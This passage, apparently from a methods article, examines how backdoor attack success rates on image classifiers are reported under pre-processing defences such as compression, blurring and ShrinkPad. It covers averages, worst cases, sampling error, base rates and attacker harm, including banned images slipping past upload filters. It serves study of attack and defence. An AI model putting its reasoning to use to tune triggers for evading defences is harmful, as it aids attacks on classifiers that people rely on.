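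Even without that column, the average can be far from an attack's success rate under a particular defense. Refool averages 74.8 percent, but it keeps 86.4 percent under DeepSweep, 93.5 percent under ShrinkPad and only 44.6 percent under compression. A website that compresses every upload would halve the attack's success, while one that only shrinks and pads pictures would hardly affect it.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the choice of defences. Filter's average is 10 points higher than BadNets' when DeepSweep is included. But a tester interested only in pre-processing might reasonably drop DeepSweep, which also retrains the model. Over the other two defences, Filter averages 57.9 percent and BadNets 58.4 percent.

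In the LADDER experiments, BadNets and FIBA both had average attack success rates of about 73 percent over eight operations, although the two Gaussian blurs cut BadNets to 15 percent or less and hardly affected FIBA. A third blur with similar results would have lowered BadNets' average to about 66 percent and raised FIBA's to about 75. Two versions of the same operation count twice in an average, so the tester's choice of operations determines how much weight each kind gets.

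An average makes sense when the weights match how often each operation occurs in practice. For instance, an attacker whose pictures will reach many websites might care about the average over those websites. None of these papers bases its weights on data about how often each operation occurs.

### The lowest value

The worst-case ASR is a better guide if the defender can choose the operation, because a defender who knows about the attack will choose the operation that works best against it. Zhang and colleagues report the ASR without a transformation, the average over transformations and the worst case, so readers can use the figure that fits their situation.

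The exact cut-off also matters less in Jiang and colleagues' table when attacks are judged by their worst-case success rate. The colour shift is then the only robust attack at any cut-off from 45 to 87 percent. With the published average, four attacks count as robust at a cut-off of 60 percent, three at 70 and one at 80.

But a worst case covers only the operations included in it, and adding another can lower it but never raise it. The 87.6 percent for the colour shift doesn't include a random change of colour, which sometimes cut its success sharply in a separate test. Hou and colleagues' own attack has a worst case of 85.0 percent over the five operations that don't involve compression. Adding two levels of JPEG compression lowers the worst case to 44.8 percent, while the average over all seven is still 80.0 percent. They describe the attack as strongly resistant to pre-processing, which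 fits the average better than the worst case.

Taken literally, the worst case is also unfair to the attacker. A blur strong enough to turn every picture grey would defeat almost any trigger, but it would make the classifier useless. The minimum should therefore cover only operations that a user would accept. If $c$ is the largest loss of clean accuracy the user will tolerate, the figure to report is

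$$R_c(S) = \min_{T:\ \text{loss}(T)\,\le\, c} R_T(S).$$

Jiang and colleagues publish clean accuracy for every test, so this is easy to calculate for their attacks.

| Attack | Lowest ASR if the user accepts a 5-point loss | Lowest ASR if the user accepts a 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Refool | 93.5% | 44.6% |
| Filter | 92.6% | 23.2% |
| BadNets | 54.6% | 41.6% |

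Compression defeats both Refool and Filter but lowers the two models' accuracy by about 7 points, so these attacks are very robust against a user who will give up at most 5 points of accuracy and not at all robust against one who will give up 10. Neither a single average nor an unrestricted worst case would show this difference.

### How much is chance

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats the ASR as an estimate of the probability that a triggered picture receives the target label. Like any estimate from a sample, it has a margin of error. If the true probability is $p$ and the tester uses $n$ pictures, the measured ASR will fall within about

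$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true value 95 percent of the time. The table shows this margin for a true rate of 70 percent. The last column gives the measured ASR that would be good evidence of a true rate above 70 percent, because an attack at exactly 70 would score that high by luck less than about 5 percent of the time.

| Triggered test pictures | Margin in points | Measured ASR needed |
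|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | ±0.9 | 71% |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | 72–73% |
| 200 | ±6.4 | 76% |
| 100 | ±9.0 | 78% |

A full CIFAR-10 test falls in the first row. Miah and Bi used 1,000 pictures for some of their tests, which is enough to distinguish a 70 percent success rate from 75 percent, but Qiu and colleagues used 200, which is too few to do so.

Even with 9,000 pictures, a result close to the threshold is inconclusive. Input-Aware's success rate after blurring, its lowest in the five tests above, was 70.6 percent, which is within the margin of error of 70 percent.

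Success rates measured on photographs have much wider margins of error. In Wu and colleagues' stop-sign experiment, the rates change in steps of 1.11 points, which suggests that each one summarises 90 results. Two of the rates, 69.99 and 71.11 percent, lie on either side of 70 but differ by a single result. The lower one is evidently 63 out of 90, which is exactly 70 percent before rounding. With so few results, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 78 percent.

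These margins account only for the choice of test pictures. Training also involves chance, so the same attack on the same data produces a somewhat different model each time. In Qi and colleagues' tests on GTSRB without a defence, WaNet's ASR averaged 70.0 percent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run average is about 62 to 78 percent. More test pictures would hardly narrow it, but ten runs with the same spread would reduce the margin from about 8 points to about 2.3.

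Some attacks vary less than this, such as Blended, whose standard deviation on CIFAR-10 was only 0.2 points before any defence. A single figure doesn't show how much an attack's success rate varies, so readers need the spread across repeated training runs.

Chance also tends to make the worst-case ASR look lower than it is. Suppose eight operations all leave a true ASR of 70 percent, and the tester measures each on a separate set of 200 pictures. The lowest of the eight results will be about 65 percent on average. The tester can avoid this bias by using one set of pictures to find the most damaging operation and another to measure its ASR.

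### Corrections for the starting point

Under a fixed cut-off, an attack that starts with a higher success rate can lose more and still count as robust. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, BadNets began at 99.98 percent and L0 at 77.6 percent. To stay above 70 percent, BadNets can lose almost 30 points, but L0 can lose fewer than 8.

Dividing the ASR after an operation by the ASR before it adjusts for differences in starting ASR. After compression, BadNets had an ASR of 41.6 percent and L0 had 35.1 percent, so BadNets looks more robust. But BadNets kept 42 percent of its original ASR and L0 kept 45 percent, so L0 looks more robust by this measure.

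The ratio should be reported with the original ASR, because a weak attack can also have a high ratio. For example, an attack whose ASR falls from 10 to 9 percent keeps 90 percent of its success.

The other starting point for setting a threshold is the base rate, which is how often a clean model makes the same error. Wu and colleagues' clean object detector missed 79.7 percent of rotated bottles, so it would meet a 70 percent threshold without any backdoor. The backdoored detector missed 94.9 percent.

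Subtracting the base rate leaves 15.2 points. But a backdoor can hide only the bottles that the clean detector would have found, which were 20.3 percent of the total. If $A$ is the measured ASR and $b$ the base rate, the share of the remaining bottles that the backdoor hid is

$$\frac{A-b}{1-b} = \frac{0.949-0.797}{1-0.797} \approx 75\%,$$

provided the backdoored detector also missed every bottle that the clean one missed. The same experiment thus gives 95, 15 or 75 percent, and a cut-off of 70 would accept two of the three. The 15 points tell a user how much worse things have become, while the 75 percent is a better measure of how reliably the trigger works.

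*Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) counts a picture as a success only if the original model didn't already assign it to the target class. As written, the formula then divides the number of successes by the whole test set, including pictures that belong to the target class and can never count. On a balanced test set with ten classes, a perfect attack would score 90 percent, and a score of 70 percent would mean success on 78 percent of the eligible pictures.

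Chen and colleagues used a different control, a "wrong key", which is a trigger other than the one the model learned. An effective attack should have a success rate of 0 percent with the wrong key. This test can reveal a model that reacts to any odd pattern in a picture. The base rate doesn't reveal this, because such a model may still classify clean pictures correctly.

### Curves instead of points

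An attack can count as robust in one paper and not in another, even when both test an operation of the same name and strength. After ShrinkPad by 2 pixels, the BadNets patch had a success rate of 22.7 percent in Li and colleagues' test and 75.2 percent in Jiang and colleagues'. With a 70 percent cut-off, the attack would count as robust only in the second test. The networks differed, and the patches and training may have differed too.

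Plotting ASR against the strength of the operation would make such results easier to compare. Li and colleagues report three points on such a curve: 100 percent with no shrinking, 22.7 percent at 2 pixels and 1.6 percent at 4. The drop is so steep that with any cut-off between 23 and 100 percent, the attack would not count as robust at 2 pixels. If ASR fell gradually, a small change in the cut-off could shift the point where the attack stops counting as robust by several pixels.

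Pasquini and Böhme drew curves like this for a trigger in face recognition. They altered only the trigger, so their curves don't show how much clean accuracy a defender would lose. When the operation applies to the whole picture, a second curve for clean accuracy would let users find the strongest setting that keeps accuracy acceptable and read off the ASR at that setting. This takes a little more testing, because the tester can reuse the trained model and only has to transform and classify the pictures again.

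### What the number means for harm

An ASR is an average over pictures, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $m$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^m$. The table shows how many attempts an attacker needs for a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

| ASR per attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3 |
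| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The attacker would need a different picture for each try if the model always gives the same picture the same answer. Somebody trying to get banned images past an upload filter may have thousands. For that person, an attack that a defence has reduced to 19 percent, which counts as a success for the defence, takes only a few minutes more work than one that counts as robust at 70 percent.

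If a face-recognition door lock allows three attempts and its owner accepts a 1 percent risk that a stranger gets in, each attempt may succeed at most 0.33 percent of the time. That is far below Qi and colleagues' 20 percent. It is also below the base rate of about 1 percent for a ten-class model with 91 percent accuracy, so such a model would be unsuitable for the lock even without a backdoor.

A low measured ASR also doesn't show that a model has no backdoor, as *Low-ASR Backdoors* found in 2026.

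Some attacks need a much higher ASR than 70 percent. Suppose a person wearing a trigger wants to stay hidden from a camera for ten frames in a row. If each frame is independent, an ASR of 70 percent gives a 3 percent chance of success, and even 99 percent gives only 90 percent. The real chances are better because neighbouring frames look alike, so a trigger that works in one will probably work in the next. But this attacker still has to avoid being detected even once, unlike the person with the banned images, who can succeed despite failing almost every time.
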